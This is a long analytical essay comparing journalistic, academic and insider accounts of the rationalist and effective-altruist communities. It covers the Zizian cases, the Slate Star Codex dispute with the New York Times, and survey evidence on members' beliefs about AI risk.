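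Her lawyer, Steven Barth, says that the agents had held the car for 36 minutes and forced both occupants out before shots were fired, "including by at least one Border Patrol Agent". In *‘Substantial concerns’*, Keays (2026) quotes him as doubting the "accuracy and forthrightness" of the officers' accounts. In *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, Keays (2026) reports that the 28 September hearing in the case was the first in more than a year. The judge was worried about how slowly the government was sharing its evidence, and set another hearing for 23 November.

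In June 2026 Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents, Rita and Richard, at their home on New Year's Eve 2022. They believe she did not act alone. The district attorney said that if she didn't fire the gun herself, she was "certainly aligned with those who did". A few hours before the deaths, her mother had texted her to apologise for the rift between them. Zajko denies any involvement, and has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. She is also charged with supplying the gun that killed Maland.

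Police arrested LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank in Maryland in February 2025. All three face state charges of trespassing and of illegally possessing guns and drugs, and LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, November 2026) reported that LaSota would act as her own lawyer in the federal case. None of these charges accuses her of killing anyone, and no jury has yet decided who was responsible for the deaths in Vermont and Pennsylvania.

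### A theory about threats

Many academics who study abusive groups treat beliefs as secondary and attribute the abuse mainly to isolation, lost sleep or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were primary in their own groups. In the Zizians' case, Brennan blames an obscure version of decision theory (the formal study of how to choose), under which they should always escalate when threatened.

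The respectable version of the argument is about blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer demands $100 and threatens to do $1,000 of damage otherwise. Once he has made the threat, paying is cheaper. But a blackmailer gains nothing by threatening someone he knows will never pay. If a firm policy of refusing cuts the chance of a threat from certainty to below 1 in 10, the expected loss falls below $100, so refusing is better than paying.

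The argument works only if the other side can predict the policy and will back off because of it. A landlord who wants his rent or an agent making a traffic stop probably knows nothing about the tenant's or driver's views on decision theory. The confrontation happens anyway, and the person who escalates suffers the full consequences. Refusing to pay a blackmailer also differs from attacking him. Brennan is therefore right to warn that if people use a decision theory to make decisions, it matters whether the theory is correct.

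It is less clear that the theory caused the violence. Brennan concedes that the Zizians have no former members to interview and that any account of them is speculative, but then calls the evidence for this explanation "unequivocal". Brennan also treats the facts of the attack on Lind and the Vermont shooting as settled. If Barth shows that the Vermont traffic stop happened differently, at least part of the explanation will need revising.

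Snyder's case is the best evidence for Brennan's view, because he seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If he killed Lind, nobody was there to make him do it, though prosecutors would still have to prove that he did it and why. Leslie supports Brennan by drawing a comparison to the 1993 siege at Waco, Texas, where negotiations failed partly because the FBI couldn't quite believe that the Branch Davidians meant what they said about the end of the world.

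Other explanations give vanity a larger role. Leslie quotes Anna Salamon of CFAR, who told the *New York Times* that LaSota and her friends had come hoping to be main characters in the story of AI, found that they weren't, and decided to be main characters anyway. One of Brennan's interviewees thought that seeing cosmic meaning in every action made small things seem very big and big things seem small, so that a gunfight with the police might feel no more momentous than an argument about the dishes. On either account, the theory about threats may have guided what they did without being the reason they wanted a fight.

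### Andy Ngo's account

Andy Ngo's *The Zizians* (2026) came out on 13 October. Ngo made his name reporting on the militant left, and his publisher advertises "exclusive access" to first-hand witnesses and family members. Relatives could add a great deal because they knew the members before they joined and can describe how they changed. They also have an understandable reason to blame a leader rather than their own child. An earlier description of the book also claimed exclusive access to court records, though most court records are public.

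The publisher also revised the book's subtitle and description. The book was originally called *The Cult of Ziz*, with the subtitle *The Rise of Trans Extremism in America*, and the publisher described the Zizians as a "transgender leftist anarchist terror group". The subtitle is now *Inside a Trans Death Cult*, and the publisher describes them as a "transgender leftist 'rationalist' group". The new description gives readers a better idea of where the Zizians came from, though "anarchist" had some basis, since Brennan also uses it. Both subtitles include "trans", and promotional text in Oregon Catalyst's *Andy Ngo has new book out* begins with "Trans violence is real".

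Being transgender doesn't explain the violence. Most of LaSota's circle were transgender women or nonbinary people, according to Leslie, but so are many people who have never hurt anyone, including many rationalists. Brennan suggests that transgender people whose families have rejected them may see such a group as a refuge, which helps explain who joined but not why anyone would attack a landlord. Gender was part of the group's theories, since members thought transgender women's minds were especially suited to AI research. That belief belongs in reporting on the group, but it doesn't support the publisher's general warning about "gender extremism".

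Independent reporting also conflicts with some of the publisher's claims. In its description of the book, the publisher counts eight violent deaths without identifying all of them, whereas the Associated Press in June and Fenton in November counted six. The Associated Press has covered the cases at length, and Leslie linked to reports by the *New York Times*, NBC and the BBC more than a year before the book appeared, yet the publisher calls the story one of the most under-reported of the decade. Ngo made a similar complaint on a conservative talk show, according to Blaze Media's *Andy Ngo exposes the Zizians* (2026).

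The publisher's most important claim is that LaSota was a Charles Manson figure with a "fatal grip" on her followers. Taft (2026) makes the same comparison in *Andy Ngo's 'The Zizians'*, written for the conservative site PJ Media. A jury convicted Manson of murders that his followers carried out. The charges against LaSota are far less serious, and by Leslie's account Snyder never met her. The comparison assumes that she directed some of the violence, which prosecutors may yet prove but have not proved so far.

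The praise for the book from Ann Coulter, Christopher Rufo and Julie Bindel is weak support for Ngo's interpretation. Coulter and Rufo are conservatives and Bindel is a feminist, but all three are well-known opponents of what they call gender or trans ideology. Bindel writes that the book confirms that this ideology "kills".

In *Zizians*, a review for Quillette, Kay (2026) puts more emphasis on the AI ideas and credits Ngo with showing how LaSota built a cult out of AI doom and Roko's basilisk. He also compares the Zizians to the followers of Johann Heinrich Schönherr, a Prussian preacher of about two centuries ago who taught that the universe grew like a water flower from two primal beings, one fiery and one watery. Immanuel Kant replied that people should then be able to live on light and water, and suggested that Schönherr try it. Schönherr did, but gave up after several days because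 he was hungry. His sect formed without chatbots or arguments about transgender rights, so Kay's comparison is a reason to doubt that a strange sect needs either to form. Kant's advice was much like Brennan's, which is to test a belief against something outside the group.

### What would show that the ideas are to blame

Brennan describes half a dozen harmful groups, which may not be an unusual number. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abusive workplaces are common, but few make the news unless they involve something strange, such as talk of demons. To test the interviewee's suspicion, a researcher would need to know how many people the community contains, how many of them ended up in harmful groups, and the same figures for similar scenes. Good comparisons would be meditation circles, activist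 houses and Burning Man camps in the same expensive region, where, Brennan notes, many people outside the community also become obsessed with psychology.

Even if rationalists joined harmful groups at a higher rate than people in other scenes, that wouldn't prove that their ideas were the cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 in 1,000 vulnerable people and 1 in 1,000 people with secure lives join a harmful group, whatever scene they are in. If 40 per cent of rationalist newcomers are vulnerable, their overall rate is 4.6 in 1,000. In a scene where only 10 per cent are vulnerable, the rate is 1.9 in 1,000. The rationalists' rate is more than twice as high, even though their ideas have had no effect. To blame the ideas, a researcher would have to show that vulnerable rationalists join harmful groups more often than equally vulnerable people elsewhere.

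The researcher would also need to record people's circumstances when they arrive, because months in an abusive group can leave a previously healthy person traumatised and unemployed. Later interviews, like Brennan's, can't easily separate the problems people brought with them from the ones they developed in the group. Even when the problems came first, the ideas could still contribute to the harm if the Sequences' promise attracts vulnerable people.

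Brennan compares people and groups within the community, who share roughly the same ideas. Mike Blume was as vulnerable as many members of the harmful groups and believed in the cause, yet Benton House was good for him. Leverage's teams fared very differently from one another despite having the same employer. These cases suggest that neither vulnerability nor rationalist belief is enough to ruin a group, and that what members do all day matters a great deal. But they can't show whether the ideas raise the risk, because almost everyone involved shared them.

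Violence is even harder to study, because only one of the groups Brennan names, the Zizians, has links to killings. If such groups arise at random, a single case is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.03 to 5.6 such groups over the same period. The Zizians don't fit the simplest story about vulnerable recruits, since many were highly educated and had jobs in technology or finance. That gives some support to Brennan's emphasis on ideas, although a well-paid programmer can still be lonely or estranged from her family.

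A narrower test would compare people who believe the same theory about threats but differ in how readily they act on their beliefs. Philosophers and mathematicians have long discussed such theories without attacking anybody, which suggests that the danger may come from the rationalist habit of taking ideas seriously. But academics also have colleagues who argue with them and would notice if they disappeared for months. The most useful comparison would be with people who took the theory just as seriously but kept their friends outside the group.

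## How access, the author's position and distrust of the press shape the accounts

Brennan learned about the harmful groups from exes, former clients and friends, and Ngo relied on witnesses and relatives, while Chivers mostly met prominent members. The writers may disagree because they saw different things, in which case having the same access should bring their verdicts closer. But it won't settle the argument if they interpret the same evidence differently. A dispute over Scott Alexander's blog is a useful test because two reporters wrote about it within eight months of each other, and the community liked one article and hated the other.

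### The Slate Star Codex dispute

In June 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, was preparing an article about Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. Alexander (2020) wrote that Metz had promised a mostly positive piece about how the blog was a gathering place for people in technology and had been ahead of others on the coronavirus. But Metz had discovered Alexander's surname, which Alexander had tried to keep secret, and intended to print it. Alexander objected, then deleted all 1,557 of his posts.

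Alexander wanted to stay anonymous mainly because of his patients. In Astral Codex Ten's *Still Alive* (January 2021), he explains that psychiatrists try to be blank slates. One of his teachers removed a photograph of his own children from his office after a patient asked about them. Alexander had also lost a job he badly wanted after an interviewer found an earlier blog under his real name, and he worried about stalkers. He admitted that none of these arguments was especially strong and that anonymity mostly made him feel safe and comfortable, but he thought the burden was on the newspaper to justify exposing him.

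The *Times*, by contrast, treated publication as the default. The Desk (2020) quotes Philip Corbett, the newspaper's standards editor, on balancing fairness and privacy against its main goal, "to tell readers what we know". Metz explained his reasons in March 2024 to the rationalist blogger Zack Davis, who published the conversation as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. Metz said that once a person is influential enough to write about, the paper withholds facts only for a very good reason, such as danger in a war zone. He added that he had found the name in less than five minutes.

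The five minutes Metz took to find Alexander's surname matter less than he thinks, because he started from the blog. Alexander feared that a patient who already knew his surname would search for it and find the blog. The *Times* doesn't seem to have applied a clear rule. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* points out that the paper had recently granted anonymity in roughly similar cases. Four *Times* journalists wrote to Alexander about the policy, and each explained it differently. Metz was right about Alexander's influence, though, and noted that even OpenAI's response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk mentioned the blog.

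More than half a million people read Alexander's explanation, and about 7,500 signed a petition supporting him. Many cancelled their *Times* subscriptions, and some technology figures campaigned for people to refuse interviews with the paper. Alexander had asked readers to email complaints to an editor, assuming that a large staff would sort them. He later apologised after learning that the editor had no such staff and that hundreds or thousands of messages had gone to the editor's own work inbox.

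In July Gideon Lewis-Kraus published "Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media" in *The New Yorker*. According to de Marco (2020), in *Scooped*, the blog's readers on Reddit mostly liked it, though opinion was more mixed on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Friedman, in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*, called it "perceptive, reasonably fair" and noted that it criticised mainly Silicon Valley's overreaction and left out Alexander's surname. Metz, now a subject of reporting himself, told Davis that it hadn't been fair to his point of view, a common complaint among people who are written about.

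Alexander left his job and returned in January 2021 on a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, under his real name, Scott Siskind. He wrote that the *Times* article probably hadn't begun as an attack, that he believed the paper had dropped it, and that he had almost no remaining quarrel with the paper. On 13 February the *Times* published the article as "Silicon Valley's Safe Space".

In the most disputed sentence, Metz wrote that Alexander had once "aligned himself" with Charles Murray, who proposed a link between race and IQ. Alexander, in *Statement on New York Times Article*, replied that he had agreed with Murray about something else, that teaching poor people to code wouldn't solve poverty and a guaranteed income might. Metz told Davis that what he wrote was true, and that people in the community often discussed race and IQ. The sentence was literally true, but it implied that Alexander agreed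 with Murray about race and IQ, which the post it cited doesn't support. Alexander's defence also simplified a little, because the passage he quoted discusses how far heredity explains differences between classes, though it doesn't mention race.

Aaronson (2021), in *Archive for February, 2021*, listed 14 objections to Metz's *Times* article. He found no false statements, but thought it made innocent facts sound sinister. It didn't mention the community's early warnings about Covid-19, although Metz had told Aaronson they were part of the reason he wanted to write it. Alexander now believed that the *Times* was punishing him for embarrassing it. The best reply came from Spiers, a former editor of the *New York Observer*, who argued in *My New Band Is* that people new to press coverage often mistake an unflattering portrait for malice. She wrote that the reporter was probably working on six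 other stories and that few people at the *Times* had heard of the blog. Matthew Yglesias, on Slow Boring, called the article terrible but thought Alexander's explanation of it too conspiratorial. Alexander's evidence for revenge was mostly a warning from unnamed people "in the know", so Spiers has the stronger case on motive, although that doesn't make the article fair.

### Did members stop talking?

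Distrust of reporters predated the dispute about the name. A Reddit user had warned others that Chivers was planning a hatchet job. In *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*, Aaronson says he had known and trusted Metz from Metz's reporting on quantum computing. He urged rationalists to speak to Metz before the dispute began. Some did, some refused, and a few were furious that Aaronson had passed on their email addresses.

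Aaronson's own position changed most clearly afterwards. On the day the article came out, he said he would still talk to journalists, including Metz. Two days later, his readers had persuaded him not to work with Metz again, though he would still talk to other reporters. Davis noticed a similar distinction in 2024. People in his circles said "Don't talk to journalists", but when he mentioned having met Metz, some explained that they meant Metz in particular.

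In *Talking to journalists*, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Katja Grace, who had pointed out Chivers's contradictory reasons for writing his book, says people around her commonly regard journalists as "frequently dishonorable and dangerous". She talks to journalists freely, and after perhaps hundreds of conversations can think of about two cases in which the coverage felt unfair or unfriendly. When *The New Yorker* called her an "oversharer", she thought it was accurate. She doesn't know whether talking freely would be safe for other people, who may have more to hide or mind more about looking odd. In *Why Talk to Journalists*, a reporter who covers AI tells people in AI safety that they have probably "over-indexed on the Cade Metz incident".

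None of this shows how many people would have talked without the dispute. The dispute didn't close the community to reporters, since Silver, Roose and Lovely all found people to interview. In October 2025, two students from a high-school newspaper attended a reading group at Lighthaven that was discussing a guide to interior decorating. M-Chronicle's *The Church of AI* reports that a member promised not to "break out the taser" in front of guests, a reference to the group's mysterious punishment for people who hadn't done the reading. The remark was almost certainly a joke, but a reporter looking for a cult could have treated it as evidence of one. The dispute probably had more effect on which reporters members trust than on whether they talk at all.

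### How access changes the result

That kind of choice can distort an account even if every quotation is accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 people in a community of 200 have been badly treated. If half the contented members but only a tenth of the mistreated ones agree to talk to a friendly writer, the writer meets 90 contented people and 2 mistreated ones, so about 2 per cent of the interviewees report harm. For a known critic, those rates might be reversed. The critic would then meet 18 contented people and 10 mistreated ones, and about 36 per cent would report harm. The true figure is 10 per cent, and neither writer would get closer to it by finding more interviewees in the same way.

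Writers also choose whom to approach. Alexander heard that the *Times* interviewed mostly sympathetic people until he deleted his blog, then turned to people who hated him. His contacts in the news business offered innocent explanations for the change, such as that a reporter might reasonably wonder what a man who deletes his life's work has to hide.

Checking quotations with sources doesn't catch every mistake. Metz wrote that the journalist Kelsey Piper had told him he needed to "somehow prove statistically which side was right". He says he checked everything with her before publication and that she objected only afterwards. Piper told Davis that she and Metz had been discussing whether Slate Star Codex drew readers into right-wing extremism, and that she had suggested ways of finding out, such as the blog's annual reader survey or traffic to right-wing sites. The article made a sensible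 suggestion about evidence sound like an absurd demand. A source who approves her own words usually can't see the surrounding text, and if she could, she might press for a kinder article.

*The Scholar's Stage*'s *The Framers and the Framed* explains such distortions without assuming malice. A reporter simplifies twice, first when deciding what to investigate and again when deciding what fits on the page. The essay quotes a former *Times* editor who recalled that reporters had to match their stories to a "narrative" editors had chosen in advance. His memories of the paper from 2004 onwards can't show what happened to Metz's article, but Aaronson's experience suggests that access wasn't the problem. He spent many hours answering Metz's questions and says he had told Metz about all 14 points he later complained of.

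Friendship with sources can give a writer better access but make it harder to use what she learns. In *Jasmine Sun is Silicon Valley's Anthropologist*, Jackson Dahl reports that Sun thinks it absurd that so few journalists live in San Francisco. Because she goes to the happy hours, she can sense a story coming before an editor in New York does, and people who trust her explain themselves instead of preparing for an attack. She pitches questions she can't yet answer, tells sources she isn't fishing for a quotation, and does about 25 interviews before forming a strong opinion. These habits protect her well against adopting a ready-made narrative, but they help less when she reaches an unwelcome conclusion about people she sees socially. Her work for *The Atlantic* and the *Times* does at least go to editors outside her circle.

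In *The Journalist and the Murderer* (1990), the journalist Janet Malcolm argued that journalists gain people's trust and then betray it, and called what they do "morally indefensible". Her example was Joe McGinniss, who lived with Jeffrey MacDonald, a doctor on trial for murdering his wife and daughters, and wrote him warm letters in prison while preparing a book that portrayed him as a psychopathic killer. Aaronson described a similar experience when he called it painful to admit how badly he had misplaced his trust in Metz. But Malcolm's claim is too sweeping. Grace has talked to far more reporters and seldom felt betrayed, and Metz had told Alexander openly what he intended to print. A writer who stays loyal to a subject can also mislead readers, as many reviewers thought Lewis had done through his closeness to Bankman-Fried.

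People who have left a group no longer depend on it and can describe pressure that current members may not mention. They may also reinterpret their whole time in the group because it ended badly. A writer who relies on one former member can't tell a general pattern from a personal quarrel. The best safeguard is to find several former members who don't share a grievance and compare their accounts with those of people who stayed, as Cohen did by including both past and current members of People Unlimited.

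Rationalists complicate the record in an unusual way by publishing their own accounts of how reporters treat them. Davis and Metz agreed that their meetings would be "on the record in both directions", and in August 2025 Davis questioned Metz about a *Times* article on Lighthaven and published the exchange as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. In an audio commentary, Metz had called the expectation that AI would soon match the human brain "an argument based on faith". When Davis pressed him, Metz said that nobody knew how to get there and that trends sometimes stop. Davis thought that explanation would have been fine in the article. Metz's view is clearer in the interview than in the commentary.

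Publishing one's own version makes it easier to catch a careless reporter, but transcripts are also selective. Davis edited both transcripts for clarity, and the first covers only part of the conversation. Alexander expected far more people to read the *Times* than his reply. A junior employee or someone from an abusive house would have a much smaller audience than he did, so the practice mostly protects people who are already prominent.

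### Four positions and the problem of power

In an invented example, the leader of a Berkeley group house has persuaded the residents to give him their savings. A friendly outsider comes to dinner and writes well about what the residents believe. A hostile outsider, who isn't invited, reads the leader's blog and exposes a bad argument in it. A rationalist who investigates hears about the money from an ex who used to live there. A former resident already knows about the money, but may not know whether the arrangement ended after she left. All four are honest, but a reader would learn about the leader's control over the residents only from the last two accounts.

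The example favors members who investigate because it assumes that they publish what they hear. Brennan claims an "unprecedented level of access and honesty" from a community that is "often hostile to outsiders". Readers can't check this because most of the interviewees are anonymous, but the interviewees did tell Brennan about drugs, panic attacks and sexual violations, which people rarely discuss with strangers. Brennan published these details even though they embarrass the community, which is better evidence of independence than a disclosure of personal ties.

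Membership still affects Brennan's judgement. One interviewee said that the early rationalists had helped newcomers who were struggling, but "pulled the ladder up behind them" once their own lives improved. Brennan wasn't sure, partly because "the rationalist community I see" supports many such people, though it fails many others. A well-connected member is likely to see more of that support than someone who is left out. But Brennan reports the disagreement, and notes in a footnote that another interviewee doesn't think the Zizians fit the pattern he had described, so readers can still use the testimony if they discount Brennan's opinion.

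A former member such as Torres knows which old texts to look for but might treat the people who worked on them as more alike than they are. An outsider such as Becker has no old quarrel with the community but can miss distinctions that members consider obvious.

In 1972 the anthropologist Laura Nader urged her colleagues to "study up", meaning to study powerful people as well as the poor and colonised people they usually wrote about. Powerful people can refuse to let an anthropologist live among them, so she recommended using documents and interviews where participant observation was impossible. Gleiberman and Ahmed both worked largely from public records, so their subjects had less control over what the two researchers saw.

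It is harder to say who is "up" in a quarrel between a newspaper and a blogger whom technology executives read. The Scholar's Stage argues that a *Times* reporter has the power, because an article can determine what people find first when they search for someone's name. Spiers had reason to see it differently, since a technology billionaire had spent $10 million to put a media company she co-founded out of business. Each view is right about some people. A method that is fair to Sam Altman, who has lawyers and a press office, could seriously harm a 23-year-old who posts on LessWrong.

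"Studying sideways," which means studying people much like oneself, describes Brennan and Sun better than "studying up." Dorien Zandbergen also studied sideways, among the hackers and New Agers of the Bay Area. She told Savage Minds that her interviewees thought about their own culture along with her, and that some were professional writers. She began photographing their full bookshelves to show how much they reflected on themselves.

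But she found that sharing a vocabulary can be misleading. Anthropologists use "liminality" for an unsettled stage in a ritual, after which people rejoin ordinary society in a new position. Her interviewees used it for a freedom from social structure that they hoped would never end. She therefore watched for cases where she and they used a concept differently, and warned that people who seem to be on the same level as the researcher may still live in a very different world. A commenter on Davis's second interview saw a similar difference in how people understand the phrase "near-religious". Rationalists tend to hear it as an accusation of ignoring evidence, but many *Times* readers are religious and may not take it as an insult.

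### The main works and how their authors worked

Differences in access explain some of the disagreement between these writers, especially about coercion, which is seldom visible in public writing or on friendly visits. They explain less of the disagreement about belief, because anyone can read most of the relevant texts. Lewis and Faux both questioned Bankman-Fried after FTX collapsed, but they wrote very different books. Chivers and Brennan had very different access, yet reached much the same view of the wider community.

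| Work | Year | Author's position | Access | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regis, *Great Mambo Chicken* | 1990 | Sympathetic outsider | Met cryonicists and space enthusiasts | Reporting |
| Frank, *Come With Us If You Want to Live* | 2015 | Outsider and democratic socialist | CFAR workshop; Yudkowsky and Vassar | Immersion journalism |
| O'Connell, *To Be a Machine* | 2017 | Outsider and literary critic | Visits to MIRI and Alcor | First-person reporting |
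| Artus, *Radical consequence and heretical knots* | 2018 | Student researcher | Effective altruists and their events in London | Interviews and observation |
| Chivers, *The AI Does Not Hate You* | 2019 | Friendly outsider | Meetups and leading members; only technical answers from Yudkowsky | Interviews, visits and online archive |
| Bernstein, *The Future of Immortality* | 2019 | Academic anthropologist | A year and a half among Moscow transhumanists | Ethnography |
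| Lewis, *Going Infinite* | 2023 | Outsider close to his subject | Bankman-Fried before and after the collapse; colleagues | Interviews and private documents |
| Faux, *Number Go Up* | 2023 | Outsider sceptical of cryptocurrency | Two visits to Bankman-Fried | Investigative reporting |
| Gleiberman, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* | 2023 | Critical academic | Public material; no interviews with members | Analysis of 4,836 texts |
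| Silver, *On the Edge* | 2024 | Partial insider | Gamblers, investors and AI researchers | Interviews |
| Gebru and Torres, "The TESCREAL Bundle" | 2024 | Critics; Torres a former longtermist | Published writing and funding reports | Textual and historical analysis |
| Ahmed and colleagues, "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" | 2024 | Critical academics | Forums, job listings, forecasts, papers and prizes | Study of public records |
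| Becker, *More Everything Forever* | 2025 | Hostile outsider | Trajan House; Ord and Sandberg | Close reading and interviews |
| Hao, *Empire of AI* | 2025 | Critical outsider | Three days at OpenAI in 2019; about 260 people interviewed | Investigative reporting |
| Taillandier and colleagues, *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* | 2025 | Academics | 61 interviews for the AI safety part | Interviews and documents |
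| Brennan, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* | 2025 | Member | Ten or more people, some with close personal ties to the author | Interviews and own experience |
| Sun, newsletter and articles | 2025 onwards | Resident of the San Francisco scene | Friends, parties and AI researchers | Off-the-record interviews and observation |
| Lovely, *Obsolete* | 2026 | Ally of the AI safety community | Hundreds of conversations | Interviews and argument |
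| Roose, *The AGI Chronicles* | 2026 | Outside reporter who shares the safety worry | More than 150 interviews with company insiders | Interviews and unpublished documents |
| Ngo, *The Zizians* | 2026 | Hostile outsider | Witnesses and relatives, according to the publisher | True-crime reporting |

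## Testing the accounts on belief, belonging and control

Most writers in the table chose whom to interview or what to quote. Anyone can answer a community survey, so surveys help show whether the people in the books are typical. But surveys are biased too, because keen members are more likely to finish a long questionnaire and people who have left may never see it.

### How much members disagree

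Scott Alexander regularly surveys readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and 5,975 of them took part in 2025, according to *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025). In *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Screwtape reports that 13 per cent were not at all worried about existential risk from AI, 22 per cent not very worried, 22 per cent neutral, 26 per cent somewhat worried and 17 per cent extremely worried. Readers with little or no worry outnumbered the extremely worried by about two to one. Screwtape, who also runs the LessWrong census, warns that the analysis relied heavily on code written by AI.

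Most of these readers belong to the outermost circle Chivers described. When asked whether they were rationalists, about 13 per cent said yes, 44 per cent chose "sorta" and the rest said no.

Whenever Alexander wrote about crime, the comments seemed full of people demanding harsher punishments, yet 86 per cent of the readers he surveyed wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter. The people who post most may not think like the thousands who only read. This is a problem for Gleiberman and Constantin, because both inferred a movement's attitudes from what some members wrote online.

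The LessWrong census reaches people closer to the centre of the community, but far fewer of them. In the 2024 edition, only 41 per cent of the 279 respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, the community's canon. After the organiser removed the most extreme answers, half of the remaining estimates for the date of the Singularity fell between 2032 and 2060.

The most senior people disagree as well. Before a private summit for leaders in the field in February 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism asked attendees how likely humanity was to die out or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to publication gave a median of 25 per cent, but their answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. Their estimates of the year by which AGI had an even chance of existing ran from 2027 to 2045, with a median of 2033. People who expected AGI sooner tended to think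 the danger greater, but only slightly. The correlation was 0.25, so the dates account for about 6 per cent of the variation in the estimates of danger. The two answers would probably be more closely correlated if these people had all adopted a ready-made doctrine.

One critic called the exercise an echo chamber. He said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, given them memos by its best-known advocates to read, and then surveyed them. An organiser replied that attendees had voted on which memos became prominent, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading any.

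The critic has a point about who attended the summit. *Big Picture AI Safety* cites a survey of 2,704 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. The questions were worded differently, but the least worried person at the summit was about as worried as a typical researcher outside it. People who think a danger is negligible seldom spend their careers on it, so this gap doesn't show indoctrination.

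Opinions also cluster by employer. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger asked AI safety researchers how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20 per cent. *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* reports a median of 80 per cent among people at MIRI and 10 per cent among people who named another employer. Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, so its median is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. MIRI may have hired people who were already pessimistic, or its staff may have persuaded one another. Only the second explanation would support the idea that belonging shapes belief, and we can't determine which is right from a single survey.

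The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* give the reasons behind such numbers. Seven of the 17 experts accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI seizes power, and two rejected it. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1 per cent and worried more that AI would make extreme inequality permanent. Three experts wanted to slow AI development, and three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake. These counts are minimums, because the interviewer didn't raise every topic with everyone. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews probably understate the disagreement by leaving out its most pessimistic side.

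### Have views moved with the evidence?

Disagreement shows that no authority settles these matters for everyone, but people can disagree for years without learning anything. Surveys repeated over time are a better test of whether they learn. In 2015 effective altruists clearly ranked global health and poverty first. Support for work on AI then rose steadily, and by 2024 the two were level at the top, with about 70 per cent of some 1,850 respondents rating each a top or near-top priority.

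Between 2022 and 2024, AI rose in the rankings while agreement with longtermism fell very slightly. If longtermism had been driving the change, the two should have risen together. The pattern fits better with people noticing what AI could do, although those who agreed with longtermism were still more likely to give AI a high priority. But different people answer the survey each time, so the averages could also have moved because some members left and others joined.

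Some of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* described ideas that had fared badly. Alex Turner said that older arguments had treated an AI as a literal-minded genie that would misread any request, whereas language models usually understand what a person means from a few words. He still thought a takeover possible, but only if a human asked for one. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's early theoretical work, saying that researchers then had no capable models to experiment on, but he said that the best work had since become experimental. Daniel Filan was less impressed by how opinion had changed. He recalled that when AlphaGo was the exciting result, many people expected the first general AI to resemble it, and he suspected that they were making the same mistake with language models. Changing views with each new breakthrough may mean that the field is prone to fashion, but it also shows that the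 field isn't closed to evidence.

Members also criticise the founding texts. Nine of the 17 thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Eight called it too insular. Four thought members did too little thinking of their own, and one of the four, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many were "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". If he is right, some of the agreement in the surveys comes from trust in a few respected people, though the surveys can't show how much.

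The LessWrong census allows a rough test of whether reading the canon improves judgement. In 2023 respondents gave probabilities for several questions whose answers later became known, such as whether the Dow Jones index would rise. The organiser gave each person a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50 per cent gives 0.25. The 80 people who answered every question averaged 0.213, and the 35 who had read nearly all the Sequences averaged 0.212. The worst forecaster had read nearly all of them, and the best had read less than a quarter. There were too few questions to rule out a small benefit, but the result is consistent with Brennan's view that the Sequences can't deliver what they seem to promise.

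On belief, the evidence favours Chivers and Taillandier's team, who found argument and doubt, over critics who describe a closed faith. It also supports the milder claim, made by Farrell and by Ahmed's team, that people near the centre share assumptions few outsiders hold. To find out how firmly members hold these assumptions, a researcher could ask several hundred of them to write down which developments over the next three years would change their estimates, and by how much. The researcher would later check whether their estimates had changed as they said they would. Including people who think the danger is exaggerated would show whether believers are more stubborn than sceptics.

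### What AI's progress does to the verdicts

Several critics judged how rationalists hold their beliefs partly by whether those beliefs are true. Becker argued on scientific grounds that AGI is a fantasy, and a fantasy that clever people build their lives around does look like a faith. But in 2026 AI found so many flaws in software that what Becker had seen as a "marketing gimmick" in Anthropic's April announcement looked real. Critics can no longer assume that people who expect machines to outdo humans at intellectual work have stopped looking at the evidence.

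AI's skill at finding software flaws supports the rationalists' forecasts about what AI would be able to do, but it doesn't show that AI will kill anyone, and no one can yet say whether their forecasts of doom will hold up. Accurate forecasts also don't show that the rationalists reasoned well. Someone who believed in 2010 that AI would transform the world, only because Yudkowsky had written it, was right, but being right didn't make them any more open-minded.

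Progress in AI affects the charge of control even less. A man who correctly predicts a hurricane still has no excuse for keeping the savings he persuaded his neighbours to hand over. A successful forecast might even make control easier, since people tend to defer to someone who has been right. Progress in AI has weakened the books that treated the technology as a delusion, but not Brennan's findings about abusive groups.

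### How closely members live and work together

Most people who answer these surveys have loose ties to the community. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 65 per cent of respondents never went to the site's meetups and 16 per cent went regularly. About 13 per cent had definitely found a job or an employee through the community, and 9 per cent had been in a relationship with someone they met there. A fifth preferred polyamory and 55 per cent preferred monogamy. Only 4 per cent of Alexander's readers regularly attended meetups. In the effective altruists' own 2024 survey, which had 2,078 respondents, most lived outside the movement's main hubs.

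The respondents also resemble one another. Nearly 92 per cent of respondents to the LessWrong census were male at birth, and about half of those who named a field worked in or studied computing. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* reports that 88 per cent of Alexander's readers are male and about half have a graduate or professional degree, compared with 14 per cent of American adults. A hobby or profession can attract a group this narrow without recruiting, so these figures are weak evidence of pressure.

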